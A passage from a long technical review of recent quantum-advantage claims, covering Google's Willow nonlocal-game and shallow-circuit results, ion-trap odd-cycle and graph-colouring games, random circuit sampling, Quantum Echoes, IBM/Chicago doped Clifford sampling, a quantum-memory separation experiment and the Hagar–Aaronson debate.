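| Grid | Input bits | Conjectured minimum depth | Equivalent success rate |
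| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 21 | 4.4 layers | 91% |
| 5 × 5 | 65 | 6.0 layers | 66% |
| 7 × 7 | 133 | 7.1 layers | 57% |
| 10 × 10 | 280 | 8.1 layers | 49% |

A circuit cannot have a fraction of a layer, so one could round the depths up. This would lower the limit at 105 qubits from about 49% to 44%, which would help Willow a little.

Calling 50% a classical limit is misleading, mainly because it isn't a bound on how often classical circuits succeed. In the magic square game, by contrast, the best classical players win 8/9 of the time. Here, 50% is the success rate at which a four-layer quantum circuit would have the same effective depth as a perfect eight-layer classical circuit. This comparison doesn't establish how often a classical circuit with four or six layers would succeed. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless claimed in their 2026 talk to "exceed classical success rates" on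 this problem. Google's announcement more carefully refers to "constrained classical strategies".

The proven threshold of 7/8 applies to success rates, but Willow's success rate was below it above about 35 qubits. Even on a grid large enough for the theorem to apply, a classical circuit could be right 60% of the time without breaking any proven limit. Kumar and colleagues note that, if the formula is taken literally at 35 qubits, a single-layer classical circuit would seem to outperform Willow. They dismiss this as an artefact of using the formula at sizes where it isn't valid. A more basic reason to dismiss it is that a lower bound on depth can't show that any circuit of that depth works.

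They also tried multiplying the theorem's formula by a constant c and comparing the resulting curves with Willow's effective depth:

- With c = 8, the classical curve is below Willow's at every size, so Willow would have no advantage.
- With c = 16, the curves cross at about 20 qubits, and Willow does better on larger grids.
- With c = 24, Willow does better at every size.

The theorem has c = 1, and the conjecture corresponds to a c of about 20. Whether Willow has an advantage therefore depends on the true value of c, which is unknown.

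### One function or many right answers

The rule of log₂(s) layers is a theorem about functions, which have one correct output for each input. The hidden linear function problem usually has many correct outputs for each input, so a classical circuit can output whichever is easiest to compute, and its output bits need not depend on every entry of the matrix.

This makes a difference on small grids. For two neighbouring qubits, the input has three bits, so the conjectured minimum is log₂(3), or about 1.6 layers. But 00 is a correct answer for all eight possible matrices, so a circuit that always outputs 00 solves the problem without any gates.

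For three qubits in a row, the input has five bits and the conjectured minimum is 2.3 layers. There are 32 possible matrices, and 000 is a right answer for all of them except the one in the worked example, which needs an odd number of 1s. A classical circuit can deal with this exception using a single AND gate:

z₁ = 0, z₂ = A₁₂ AND A₂₃, z₃ = 0.

If at least one of the two entries is 0, the output is 000, which is correct. If both are 1, the output is 010, which is correct for the exceptional matrix and for the seven others with both entries equal to 1. Five of those seven have only 000 in their null-space, so any answer is correct. The other two also have 101, which requires only that z₁ and z₃ be equal.

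So if the conjecture is meant to cover every grid size, it is false for the smallest ones. It may still hold at 105 qubits, where there is more room for the theorem's loops, but this shows that the rule for functions doesn't automatically extend to problems with many right answers.

Google's choice of random matrices may also make the task easier for shallow classical circuits. The theorem requires only a few difficult matrices, such as those with long loops, while Google averaged over random ones. If the gates split the grid into disconnected groups of qubits, a circuit can solve each group separately. When each entry is 1 with probability 0.25, a qubit is connected to only about one neighbour on average, and most groups are small. Google's main data set used a probability of 0.5, which on a large square grid is exactly the threshold above which one connected group spans the grid.

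A fairer test would be to run well-designed classical circuits with four to six layers on the same random matrices. This would need no quantum hardware, but the preprint does not report such a test. Without one, it is unclear whether these circuits can reach 60%.

### Do repeated runs count as depth?

Effective depth counts two runs of a four-layer circuit as one circuit with eight layers. Kumar and colleagues took the measure from benchmarking, where engineers call it "time-to-solution". It is a reasonable measure of the total work a noisy processor has to do, but it differs from circuit depth, because two chips could run the circuit side by side and the depth would still be four.

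The average also leaves out the risk of failure. At a success rate of 60%, two runs contain at least one right answer 84% of the time. It takes three runs, or 12 layers, to raise that chance above 7/8. No number of runs guarantees a right answer, whereas the conjectured classical minimum of about eight layers is for a circuit that is always right.

Someone also has to find out which run was right. A checking circuit produces a single yes or no that depends on every bit of the input and the proposed answer, almost 400 bits at 105 qubits. This function has only one right output for each input, so the log₂ rule does apply, and the check needs at least nine layers of two-input gates. Those layers alone would put Willow's total above the conjectured classical minimum, even without counting the quantum circuit.

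The comparison also depends on how gates are counted in the quantum and classical circuits. In the theorem, the quantum circuit receives the matrix as part of its input, so a CZ gate that acts only if a certain entry is 1 has three inputs, the two qubits and the entry. *Quantum advantage with shallow circuits* notes that one- and two-qubit gates can replace such gates at constant depth, but this takes more than four layers and requires a type of gate that Google's circuits don't contain. On Willow, the control computer reads the matrix beforehand and leaves out the CZ gates that aren't needed, so the circuit stays at four layers. If classical circuits could also use three-input gates, the conjectured minimum at 105 qubits would drop from 8.2 layers to log₃(294), or about 5.2, which is below Willow's effective depth of 6.7.

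These issues matter for the claim that Willow did something classical circuits of similar depth cannot. They don't matter much for comparing quantum processors with one another, which is how the preprint's supplement presents effective depth, because any fixed conversion will do.

### An easy problem for an ordinary computer

Bravyi, Gosset and König point out that a classical computer can solve the problem in polynomial time if there is no limit on depth. Using ordinary linear algebra, the computer finds independent strings v that generate the null-space, calculates q(v) for each, and solves the equations z·v = q(v)/2 (mod 2) for z. In the three-qubit example, the only such string is 111, so there is one equation. For 105 qubits, the calculation takes on the order of a million elementary steps, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

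An ordinary computer can also simulate the quantum circuit. Once the matrix is fixed, the circuit contains only H, S and CZ gates, which makes it a Clifford circuit. A general simulation would have to track 2¹⁰⁵ amplitudes, about 4 × 10³¹. For a Clifford circuit, the computer only has to keep a list of n products of Pauli measurements whose results are certain. At the start, these are the Z measurements on the individual qubits. A Hadamard gate turns Z into X, a CZ gate turns X on one qubit into X on that qubit times Z on the other, and an S gate turns X into Y. Each gate replaces one Pauli product with another, so the list never gets longer. In the three-qubit example, the final list implies that ZZZ gives −1, so the number of 1s in the readout is odd.

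For 105 qubits, such a list takes up less than 3 kilobytes. Kumar and colleagues checked Willow's answers with Stim, a simulator built for circuits of this type. The advantage they claim is therefore in circuit depth, not in running time, which was the measure in Willow's better-known results.

Easy simulation is a strength for benchmarking because engineers can compute the right answers and score every run as readily for a chip with thousands of qubits as for one with 105.

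## Nonlocal games on other quantum hardware

Google's players were neighbouring qubits on one chip. Physicists at the University of Oxford have won a nonlocal game with players in separate pieces of apparatus about two metres apart. Other groups have kept the players on one device and used a harder game to benchmark 18 processors, only one of which beat the classical limit.

### The odd-cycle game

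The Oxford team, working with Adán Cabello in Seville, wanted a game whose classical limit is obvious without a formal proof. In *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game*, Drmota, Main and colleagues (2024) explain it using a round table with an odd number of seats. It is impossible to lay red and blue plates around the table so that neighbouring plates always differ, because alternating the colours leaves two matching plates where the circle closes.

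Alice and Bob try to convince a referee that they have done it anyway. The referee asks each of them for the colour at one seat. In half of the questions, both players get the same seat and must name the same colour. In the other half, Bob gets the seat next to Alice's, always on the same side, and they must name different colours. A table with n seats has 2n questions, all equally likely.

If both players memorise the same colouring, they lose only the question about the two matching neighbours. Memorising different colourings doesn't help. Their answers can be arranged in a ring: Alice's for seat 1, Bob's for seat 2, Alice's for seat 2, Bob's for seat 3, and so on. To win every question, the colour would have to change at exactly n of the 2n steps. But the number of colour changes around a ring is always even, and n is odd. The classical limit is therefore 1 − 1/(2n), which is 5/6, or 83.3%,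 for three seats.

Quantum players share a Bell pair and assign each seat a direction in which to measure their qubit. If two players' directions are an angle δ apart, their answers agree with probability cos²(δ/2). Perfect alternation would require directions 180° apart for neighbouring seats. With three seats, the players space their directions evenly around the circle, 120° apart, which is 60° too little. Alice then turns all her directions by 30°, half the shortfall. Her direction is now 30° from Bob's when they have the same seat and 150° from his when they have neighbouring seats, so they win either type of question with probability cos²(15°), or 93.3%.

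With n seats, perfect quantum players win with probability cos²(π/4n). Classical players put the whole mismatch on one question, while quantum players spread it over all 2n. The chance of losing grows with the square of the angle, so many small mismatches cause fewer losses than one large one. At 19 seats, the best classical players lose 2.6% of rounds and perfect quantum players lose 0.17%.

### Two ions in separate traps

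In Oxford, each player has a trap holding one strontium ion, and two of the ion's internal states serve as the qubit. To entangle the ions, a laser pulse excites both at once. Each ion emits a photon whose polarisation is entangled with the ion's state, and optical fibres carry the two photons to a central station that measures them jointly. Certain patterns of detector clicks signal that the ions are entangled, although they have never been near each other. Entangling them takes about 30 milliseconds on average. The referee sends out the questions only after this signal, and the rest of the round takes about 0.6 milliseconds.

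The team played 101,000 rounds at tables with 3 to 27 seats. On average, the players reached 97.8% ± 0.3% of the best winning rate that quantum theory allows. For three seats, that average corresponds to winning about 91% of rounds, and Drmota and colleagues report beating the classical limit by about 26 standard deviations. The advantage was clear for up to 19 seats, where the same average would give a winning rate of 97.6%, against a classical limit of 97.4%. Most of the losses came from imperfect entanglement.

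In a separate run of 134,000 rounds, the players chose their own seats independently, which makes the game a Bell test. The team used it to calculate the largest share of rounds that local, prepared answers could explain. With five seats, such answers lose at least 10% of rounds, but the ions lost only about 4.6%. Prepared answers could therefore explain at most 46% of the rounds, leaving 54% ± 2% unexplained. A perfect version of the standard CHSH test would leave only 41% unexplained.

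Tucker, Weeks and colleagues (2026) later used the same apparatus for a game in which two players try to meet, described in *Quantum Nonlocal Games on Graph Ensembles*. The players start at random sites on a ring of either three or six sites, and are not always told the ring's size. Each must move one step, and they win if they land on the same site or cross paths. Classical players can win at most 58.33% of the time. The success rate with the Oxford ions was 59.92% ± 0.08%, compared with a theoretical 60.86% for the strategy used. This exceeds the classical limit by 20 standard deviations, but the advantage is only 1.59 percentage points.

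### Distance, random questions and lost particles

Separate traps prevent crosstalk because a laser aimed at Alice's ion doesn't disturb Bob's, and each control system receives only its own player's question.

However, separating the traps by two metres does not exclude every signal between them. Light covers that distance in about 7 nanoseconds, while reading out an ion takes 550 microseconds. At that readout speed, the traps would have to be about 170 kilometres apart for both players to finish before light could carry a question from one to the other.

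Drmota and colleagues still call their game "free of loopholes". They argue that the rules already forbid communication, and that distance could not separate one player's question from the other's answer because a single referee issues both questions. This is reasonable if the aim is to play the game as written, but it is a weaker standard than the one Brassard and colleagues set, which requires the players to be too far apart for a signal at the speed of light to pass between them in time. For the Bell test, Drmota and colleagues accept that the players would need to be farther apart.

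Other experiments have met that condition. A 2015 Bell test used electron spins 1.3 kilometres apart, and a 2023 test used superconducting circuits, the technology behind Willow. Drmota and colleagues list both among the loophole-free Bell tests, in which the measurements are too far apart for light to travel between them before they finish. Superconducting qubits can therefore pass the strictest version of the test, but not when they are neighbours on one chip.

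Random questions guard against players who know the question in advance and prepare for it. In the Oxford experiment, the referee drew a new question for each round after the ions were entangled. According to Drmota and colleagues, the 2022 photonic magic square experiment did not change its questions from shot to shot.

That experiment also had to ignore rounds in which a detector missed a photon, and to assume that the remaining rounds were typical. Classical players could exploit this assumption. Suppose there are three seats and their plan fails only when Alice is asked about seat 3 and Bob about seat 1. If Alice claims to have lost her photon whenever she is asked about seat 3, the players win every round that counts, which is better than quantum theory allows. To avoid suspicion, they can use shared random numbers to change where the plan fails from round to round, so that Alice reports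 a lost photon a third of the time at every seat.

The Oxford team closed the detection loophole by counting every round that began with entangled ions, which was possible because ions can be read out almost every time.

The Oxford apparatus could not yet have beaten the classical limit in either of Google's games. Drmota and colleagues say that playing the magic square game with separated ions would need a second ion in each trap and better entanglement than their apparatus could provide. They also judge existing GHZ states across three separate systems too poor to win the three-player parity game.

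### The 14-vertex colouring game

Having the players share a device is less of a problem when the aim is to benchmark a processor, and the game can be chosen for its difficulty. *Application-level Benchmarking of Quantum Computers using Nonlocal Game Strategies* (Furches, Chehade and colleagues, 2023) uses a game based on a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) connecting some of them. The paper was published in *Quantum Science and Technology* in December 2025.

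The graph has 14 vertices and 37 edges. Alice and Bob claim to have coloured it with four colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The referee gives each of them a vertex. If they receive the same vertex, they must name the same colour, and if an edge joins their vertices, they must name different colours. There are 14 questions of the first type and 74 of the second, because the referee can assign the two ends of each edge in either order.

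The graph needs five colours because one vertex is connected to all 13 others, which already require four. The best classical plan is to give this vertex a colour that appears only once among the others. One edge then joins two vertices of the same colour, so the players lose on two questions, one for each order of those vertices.

With a classical strategy, Alice and Bob must lose at least two of the 88 questions. If they lost only an edge question, they would agree on the colour of every vertex, so they would also lose the same edge with its vertices swapped. If they lost only a vertex question, Alice's colouring would be a valid four-colouring of the graph, which doesn't exist. The classical limit is therefore 86/88, or 97.7%.

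Quantum players can win every round using two Bell pairs, as in the magic square game. Each player reads out two qubits, and the four possible results stand for the four colours. The strategy depends on assigning each vertex an arrow of length 1 in four-dimensional space, so that any two vertices joined by an edge have perpendicular arrows. This is possible for this graph, even though it has no valid four-colouring.

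*Nonlocal Games as Cross-Platform Quantum Benchmarks* (Than, Furches and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for turning each arrow into a measurement. Its formulas imply that players whose arrows are an angle δ apart name the same colour with probability cos²δ. This is 1 for the same vertex and 0 for neighbours, as the rules require. No vertex has a fixed colour, so if the referee keeps asking both players about one vertex, their answers always match but each of the four colours comes up about a quarter of the time.

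### One pass in eighteen

Furches and colleagues ran the game on twelve IBM processors and two from Rigetti, all superconducting. None of them beat the classical limit. Than and colleagues then tried four trapped-ion machines, and one of them did:

| Processor | Type | Winning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue (Duke University) | trapped ions | 98.2% ± 0.3% |
| *Classical limit* | | *97.7%* |
| Aria (IonQ) | trapped ions | 95.3% ± 0.1% |
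| Silver (University of Maryland) | trapped ions | 95.2% ± 0.3% |
| Gold (Duke University) | trapped ions | 94.5% ± 1.3% |
| Sherbrooke (IBM) | superconducting | 94.3% ± 0.2% |
| Hanoi (IBM) | superconducting | 92.5% ± 0.5% |
| Ankaa-3 (Rigetti) | superconducting | 91.8% ± 0.3% |
| Eleven others (IBM and Rigetti) | superconducting | 78.1% to 87.3% |

Blue beat the best classical strategy by about half a percentage point, losing an average of 1.6 out of every 88 questions, compared with two for that strategy. Than and colleagues calculate that a machine at or below the classical limit would have at most about a 5 in a million chance of scoring this well.

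Random answers win 59 of the 88 questions on average, or 67%, so the low scores are worse than they look. Furches and colleagues give the rate for random guessing as 59%, apparently mistaking the number of questions for a percentage. The ranking is not entirely fair to the older IBM machines, though, because eleven of them ran an early version of the circuit that needed eight two-qubit gates to prepare the shared state. Sherbrooke, the Rigetti chips and the ion traps ran a later version that needs only two.

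Noise lowers the win rate most on questions about a single vertex, where one misread bit makes the answers fail to match. Blue won 95.9% of these questions and 98.6% of the edge questions, for which 12 of the 16 possible readouts are correct.

As on Willow, the players shared one device. Than and colleagues found no signs of communication between the players in Blue's data, but they concede that their test was too weak to detect it at the relevant level. They argue that stray light in the trap would lower the score rather than raise it.

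### Google's games on an IBM chip

Vono, Santos and Toledo (2026), in *Experimental Quantum Hardware Benchmarks of Flat Non-Clifford Hypergraph States, Antipodal Obstructions*, ran the magic square and the parity game on a 156-qubit IBM Heron r2 processor. The processor won 96.85% ± 0.09% of magic square rounds, 1.45 percentage points less than Willow. Correcting for readout errors raised the figure to 98.35%, so readout seems to account for about half of the losses, but players could not achieve the corrected score in a real game.

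The two chips differ much more clearly in the parity game. IBM's winning rate fell from 89.4% with 6 players to 72.6% with 20 and 59.5% with 30. Willow's was probably still about 70% with 45. The IBM figures come from only eight sets of questions for each number of players, so they are less certain than their error bars of about half a percentage point suggest.

### The case for games as benchmarks

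The main argument for grading processors this way is that the classical limit is fixed. Better classical algorithms have several times challenged claims that a quantum computer is faster than any classical one, but no algorithm can raise the colouring game's limit above 86/88. Stephens (2025), in *Demonstrating a Quantum Edge in a Coloring Game*, therefore describes the Oxford result as impossible to rebut. This is right about the limit, though a sceptic can still question whether the players were really unable to communicate. The argument also does not cover Google's 105-qubit problem, whose classical limit is a conjecture.

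A game also tests a whole circuit at once, which can reveal problems that tests of individual parts do not. IonQ advertises a two-qubit gate fidelity of 99.6% for Aria, and the Duke team measured 99.5% for Blue. The two machines also have almost identical readout errors, yet Aria lost 4.7% of rounds and Blue only 1.8%. This may be because Than and colleagues used Aria through a cloud service and could not check its condition when they ran the game.

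Kumar and colleagues found coherent errors with their larger tasks, but not with random gates. If a gate always turns a qubit slightly too far, the other gates in a random circuit keep changing the direction of the error, so repeated errors tend to look like ordinary noise.

In a GHZ state they can add up instead. If each of 71 otherwise perfect qubits picks up an unwanted phase of 1 degree, the two parts of the state are 71 degrees out of phase, and the players win 66% of rounds instead of all of them. If tested one at a time, each qubit would give a wrong result less than once in 10,000 runs. Google's team had to correct an unwanted phase of this general kind in the inequality experiment.

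In a preliminary run on IBM hardware with 50 players and two fixed sets of questions, Vono and colleagues measured a winning rate of 47.4% ± 0.6%. Random errors can only pull the rate towards 50%, so a rate clearly below 50% suggests a systematic error. An average phase error of 2 degrees per qubit would be enough to push the rate below 50%.

Rui Soares Barbosa, of the International Iberian Nanotechnology Laboratory, discusses this idea in a comment that *Science* published with Google's paper. ABC Color quotes him as saying that such tests "could become benchmarks" for quantum hardware. He adds that the processors could also become laboratories for exploring the border between quantum and classical behaviour in many-particle systems.

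### Limits of the benchmarks

A four-qubit game tests only the four qubits it uses. Vono and colleagues chose theirs using the latest calibration data for all 156 qubits on the chip, so their score of 96.85% reflects some of its best qubits. The score also depends on how well the team prepares the circuits. Their first attempt at the magic square won 91.20% of rounds. Optimising the circuits with software cut the average number of two-qubit gates from 7.3 to 3.0 and raised the score to 96.56%, and searching for the best qubits added the last 0.3 points. The gain from better preparation was almost four times the remaining gap to Willow, so differences between companies' scores partly reflect how much work each team put into its experiment.

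Any one game will also stop being informative once most machines pass it. Than and colleagues expect this to happen to the 14-vertex game and suggest moving to larger graphs, whose classical limits are even closer to 100%. The parity game can also be made larger by adding players.

A more serious limitation is that the magic square and the parity game use only Clifford gates, while powerful quantum algorithms also need other gates. Vono and colleagues therefore tried three-player games with a CCZ gate, which flips the sign of a state only if all three qubits are in |1⟩. In one of them, the IBM chip won 83.95% ± 0.29% of rounds, compared with a classical limit of 75%. But even perfect qubits would win only 88.28% of rounds with that strategy, so not every loss in this game is a hardware error.

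It is also unclear how well a good score predicts performance on other tasks. Proctor, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking quantum computers*, warn that bad benchmarks can misdirect research, and a game would do this if engineers tuned their chips to win it at the expense of other tasks. The colouring game uses four two-qubit gates on the ion traps and finishes within a few milliseconds. Useful programs would be far longer, and Infobae notes that general-purpose quantum computing would need error correction, which Google's experiments did not use. Neither Furches and colleagues nor Than and colleagues show that the machines with the highest winning rates are the best at chemistry or any other practical problem.

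## Quantum advantage in speed and memory

Most claims of quantum advantage are about speed. A quantum processor finishes a task in minutes or hours, and researchers estimate that the best known classical method would take years on a supercomputer. Such an estimate can fall sharply if someone finds a faster classical method, while the classical limits in the games are fixed. A 2025 experiment on memory also has a fixed classical limit, because the limit has been proved mathematically.

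### Random circuit sampling

In random circuit sampling, a computer receives a circuit of randomly chosen gates and has to produce bit strings with the same probabilities as a perfect run of that circuit. The strings have no practical use. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (Hangleiter, 2026) explains that researchers chose the task to suit quantum devices and to be as hard as possible for classical ones.

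The usual score is the linear cross-entropy benchmark,

XEB = 2ⁿ⟨p(x)⟩ − 1,

where n is the number of qubits and p(x) is the probability that a perfect circuit would give the string x. The average runs over the strings the device actually produced. Interference makes some strings likelier than others. A device that guesses at random gets an average p(x) of 1/2ⁿ and scores 0. A perfect device produces the likelier strings more often, which doubles the average and gives a score of 1.

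Google first claimed a quantum advantage in random circuit sampling in 2019, using 53 qubits. Its two-qubit gates failed about 0.6% of the time and its readouts about 4%, and these errors accumulate over a circuit. Experiments on superconducting chips have scored only about 0.1% on the cross-entropy benchmark, and at that score it takes about a million samples to tell the device from random guessing.

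The low score also made the task easier for classical computers, which only had to match it. Researchers simulated Google's experiment two years later, and according to Hangleiter a classical computer can now match its samples within minutes. Hangleiter knows of no simulation of the later random circuit sampling experiments, which include runs on 70 and 83 superconducting qubits and on 98 trapped ions.

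Google announced a larger run on Willow in December 2024. *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025) estimates a fidelity of 0.001 after 40 cycles of gates and a classical simulation time of about 10²⁵ years on the supercomputer Frontier. Estimates for classical simulation depend on the best method known at the time and on how much memory the computer may use. For this reason, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) gives only the estimates for unlimited memory, which are lower. In that experiment, an IBM processor produced a million samples from a 61-qubit circuit in 19 seconds.

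The main difficulty is checking the answers, because the score requires the ideal probabilities p(x), which no classical computer can calculate for the largest circuits. Researchers therefore estimate the score from smaller or simpler circuits. Later calculations confirmed Google's estimate for its 2019 experiment within the error bars.

A high score doesn't guarantee a high fidelity. Some fast classical algorithms cut the circuit into small pieces, which ruins the fidelity but preserves part of the score. For circuits like Google's, their score is multiplied by about e^(−0.4) to e^(−0.5) with each cycle. If the same rates applied to Willow's circuits, the best of these algorithms would score about one ten-millionth after 40 cycles. Willow's fidelity at that depth is 0.001, which corresponds to a factor of e^(−0.17) per cycle.

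Hangleiter concludes that random circuit sampling has demonstrated quantum advantage, and compares the evidence to the Bell tests of the 1980s, which were convincing but still had loopholes. But when he informally asked people in the field, fewer than half thought anyone had achieved it.

### Quantum Echoes

In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, an algorithm that produces a number instead of a set of samples. Willow runs a random circuit, applies an X gate to one qubit and runs the circuit backwards. It then applies a Z gate to a second, distant qubit, repeats the first three steps and measures Z on the second qubit. The average over many runs is a second-order out-of-time-order correlator, which shows how a small disturbance spreads.

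Without the X gate, the forward and backward runs would cancel and the result would always be +1. With it, the average depends on the details of the circuit, but only if the circuit contains gates outside the Clifford set. A Clifford circuit would turn the X gate into a single product of Pauli operations, and the result would again always be +1. Non-Clifford gates turn it into a sum of many products, up to 4ⁿ for n qubits, whose contributions interfere. Google's claim concerns the part of the signal that comes from combinations of different products, because classical approximations handle this part badly.

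Google could compare Willow's values with exact calculations for 40 qubits. The signal-to-noise ratios in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* imply that the correlation with the exact values was 0.97 for Willow and 0.59 for a classical approximation. On a simpler version of the task, the approximation was about as accurate as Willow.

The speed claim is for 65-qubit circuits. Willow took 2.1 hours per circuit, and Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long. Exact answers were not available at this size, so Google projected Willow's accuracy from an error model, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.88 to 0.94.

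Chen and Devoret (2025), in *Our quantum hardware*, call this the first "verifiable quantum advantage". The result is verifiable in the sense that another sufficiently accurate quantum computer should get the same number. This is an improvement on random circuit sampling, where every run gives different strings, but a classical computer cannot do the check at 65 qubits.

The figure of 13,000 is also open to question. According to *The NISQ Trap* (Hagar, 2026), it refers to a calculation that keeps every gate and has limited memory. The supplement to Google's paper also describes a method that leaves out some gates and takes minutes to hours per circuit on Frontier, at an estimated accuracy similar to Willow's. Google ruled this method out because nobody can determine its error at 65 qubits without an exact simulation or an extrapolation. The objection is reasonable, but Willow's own accuracy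 at that size is also an extrapolation.

*Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, 2026) tests another classical method, which had been used to refute earlier claims of quantum advantage. With moderate computing resources, the method already failed on two 23-qubit circuits. The researchers work at Google, and their result does not settle the question about leaving out gates.

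### The IBM and Chicago experiment

In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), Martiel, Chung and colleagues at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to make sampling easier to trust by building checks into the circuit. They started with a Clifford circuit, for which certain products of Pauli measurements have a known result if no errors occur. They used helper qubits to measure some of these products and discarded every run in which any result was wrong.

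A Clifford circuit is easy to simulate, so the team adds T gates, which multiply |1⟩ by e^(iπ/4) and make simulation much harder. They put these gates only where the checks would not detect a Z error. A T gate there doesn't disturb the checks, so they still detect the same errors.

The team can measure the fidelity of the Clifford version directly, without assumptions about the noise. They then subtract the largest loss of fidelity that the T gates could cause by making previously harmless errors harmful, which gives a lower bound on the fidelity of the hard circuit.

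The first version used a chain of 70 qubits with 468 T gates and produced 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes. The University of Chicago's announcement of 30 July 2026, *IBM, UChicago demonstrate ‘quantum advantage,’ outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer*, quoted IBM's research director Jay Gambetta: "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) followed with a classical simulation in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They worked along the chain of qubits from one end to the other, because tracking all 70 qubits through time would require 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Only 35 CZ gates connect each pair of neighbours, and each gate doubles the number of possibilities to track, so the largest table had 2³⁵ entries. The T gates act on single qubits, so they did not make the table larger.

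The calculation took 37.3 minutes for all 2,051 strings on 256 graphics processors. Manabe and colleagues estimated that producing samples of the same quality as IBM's would take 10.6 minutes, less time than the quantum processor needed. But the simulation also supported IBM's method of checking, giving an estimated fidelity of 0.35, consistent with IBM's lower bound of 0.284.

IBM and Chicago then revised the experiment, with Manabe's team as co-authors. The new circuit has 64 qubits in a ring, 73 layers of CZ gates and 314 T gates. A ring has no end to start from, so the same kind of calculation must track two cuts at once, which roughly squares the size of the table. Manabe and colleagues find the new circuit infeasible for the exact methods they considered.

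The revised experiment produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.349 at 95% confidence. The team kept only about one run in 2,600. Discarding the others is error detection, although the University of Chicago's announcement called it error correction.

The fidelity bound assumes that the noise consists of random Pauli errors and that the T gates add no noise. The second assumption is plausible because IBM's hardware implements a T gate by shifting the timing reference for later pulses. The team also tested the bound on circuits with 5 and 75 T gates, whose fidelity can be estimated in other ways, and the bound held. The difficulty of classical simulation is less certain, because the evidence for it consists of two unproved conjectures about large circuits and the failure of known methods on this one. Martiel and colleagues expect simulation times to change.

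### Twelve qubits against 62 bits

*Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (Kretschmer, Grewal et al., 2025) describes a task that limits memory instead of time. One player, Alice, receives the description of a random 12-qubit state, and the other, Bob, receives a random Clifford measurement. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then produce a string that the measurement would be likely to give for Alice's state. The score is the XEB.

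With qubits, Alice prepares the state and sends it to Bob, who measures it. A classical message is harder to write because the state has 4,096 amplitudes and Alice doesn't know which measurement Bob has, so the message must be useful for all of them. Kretschmer and colleagues proved that the number of classical bits needed for a fixed score must grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of qubits.

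In the experiment, Alice and Bob were the same trapped-ion processor at two different times, so the message was whatever the processor stored in between. The processor's average score was 0.427 ± 0.013 over 10,000 trials. A classical device would need at least 78 bits of memory to match that average. To allow for statistical error, the team lowered the score by five standard errors, which reduces the minimum to 62 bits. They also found a classical method that needs at most 382 bits, so the true minimum is between 62 and 382 bits.

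No algorithm can reduce the requirement below 62 bits. The answers are easy to score because an ordinary computer can handle 4,096 amplitudes. The claim is narrow, however, because any phone has billions of times more memory than the task requires, and the comparison counts only what passes from Alice to Bob, not the electronics that hold their instructions.

As in Google's magic square experiment, the players were not truly separate. The team generated Bob's random measurement before the processor had prepared Alice's state, so the processor could in principle have had access to it. Alice could then have worked out a likely answer and sent just 12 bits. A second loophole is that the ions have more internal states than the two that serve as a qubit, so the processor might have stored information outside the 12 qubits. A larger gap between quantum and classical memory would make this less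 plausible. With 26 nearly perfect qubits, a classical strategy would need at least 1.1 million bits to match the quantum result.

### The dispute between Hagar and Aaronson

In July 2026 Amit Hagar, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, argued that speed claims from processors without error correction keep failing in the same way. He wrote that within 18 months, every flagship demonstration except Quantum Echoes had been matched classically, turned out to have an easy structure, or been covered by a theorem about classical simulation.

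Hagar's explanation for the pattern is the best part of the argument. Noise restricts these processors to shallow or highly structured circuits, and the same features help classical algorithms. One example is a set of IBM experiments on a one-dimensional magnet whose equations Hans Bethe solved in 1931. The first IBM and Chicago circuit, which came out two weeks after Hagar's paper, fits the pattern well because its chain structure made the classical simulation possible. The ring version fits less well because it removed that structure and still ran with similar fidelity.

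The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a co-author of the memory experiment, replied a week later in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*. He argued that, barring a breakthrough in algorithms, sampling experiments had clearly begun outperforming existing classical computers about two years earlier. The case is strongest for Quantinuum's trapped-ion experiments, whose scores are much higher than those of superconducting chips.

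Aaronson and Hagar disagreed most about a 2025 theorem that, according to Hagar, "closed" Willow's sampling result. Aaronson objected that the running time of the paper's algorithm grows exponentially with circuit depth. Hagar answered in the comments that the main theorem avoids this, because noise erases the effect of the early layers and the algorithm only has to simulate the last few. Aaronson replied that Google and Quantinuum still measured a clear signal, so noise did not yet dominate. Hagar countered that a signal can remain even after noise erases the effect of the early layers, and that it is an open question whether the algorithm would be practical for these experiments.

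Aaronson has the better case. Hagar acknowledges that the theorem depends on an unproved assumption about noise, that it concerns the limit of large circuits, and that nobody has reproduced Willow's samples. Aaronson already accepts that noisy processors cannot keep an advantage indefinitely as they grow, but that does not mean a classical computer can match Willow today. Hangleiter adds that such theorems assume a constant error rate per gate, whereas engineers have so far reduced error rates as they added qubits.

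Hagar also includes a 2025 trapped-ion simulation of interacting electrons in this pattern. But Hagar says that the classical algorithm reproduces only the cases without interactions, and that the experiment's central claim still stands. Aaronson names simulations of this type, along with Quantum Echoes, as candidates for an advantage that others can verify.

Hagar's objection about checking is stronger. Researchers use the measured score to argue that classical computers can't reproduce an experiment, but at the largest sizes they have to estimate the score by extrapolation. Aaronson agrees that checking the samples directly seems as hard as faking them. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) includes verifiability and usefulness among the five properties of an ideal advantage, and random circuit sampling has neither.

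The mathematician Gil Kalai, who joined the discussion, is more sceptical than Hagar and considers the claims false or inconclusive. He complains, among other things, that Google never published the individual gate fidelities from 2019, so outsiders cannot recalculate the fidelity it predicted for the whole circuit.

The dispute is about speed, which is not what Google claims for its four contextuality experiments.

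### What each claim limits

| Experiment | What it limits | Classical limit | Can anyone check the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magic square game | Communication | Proved | Yes, from the rules |
| Kochen–Specker–Bell inequality | No resource; results must be fixed and independent of context | Proved, if measurements do not disturb one another | Yes, from the products of the results |
| GHZ parity game | Communication | Proved | Yes, from the rules |
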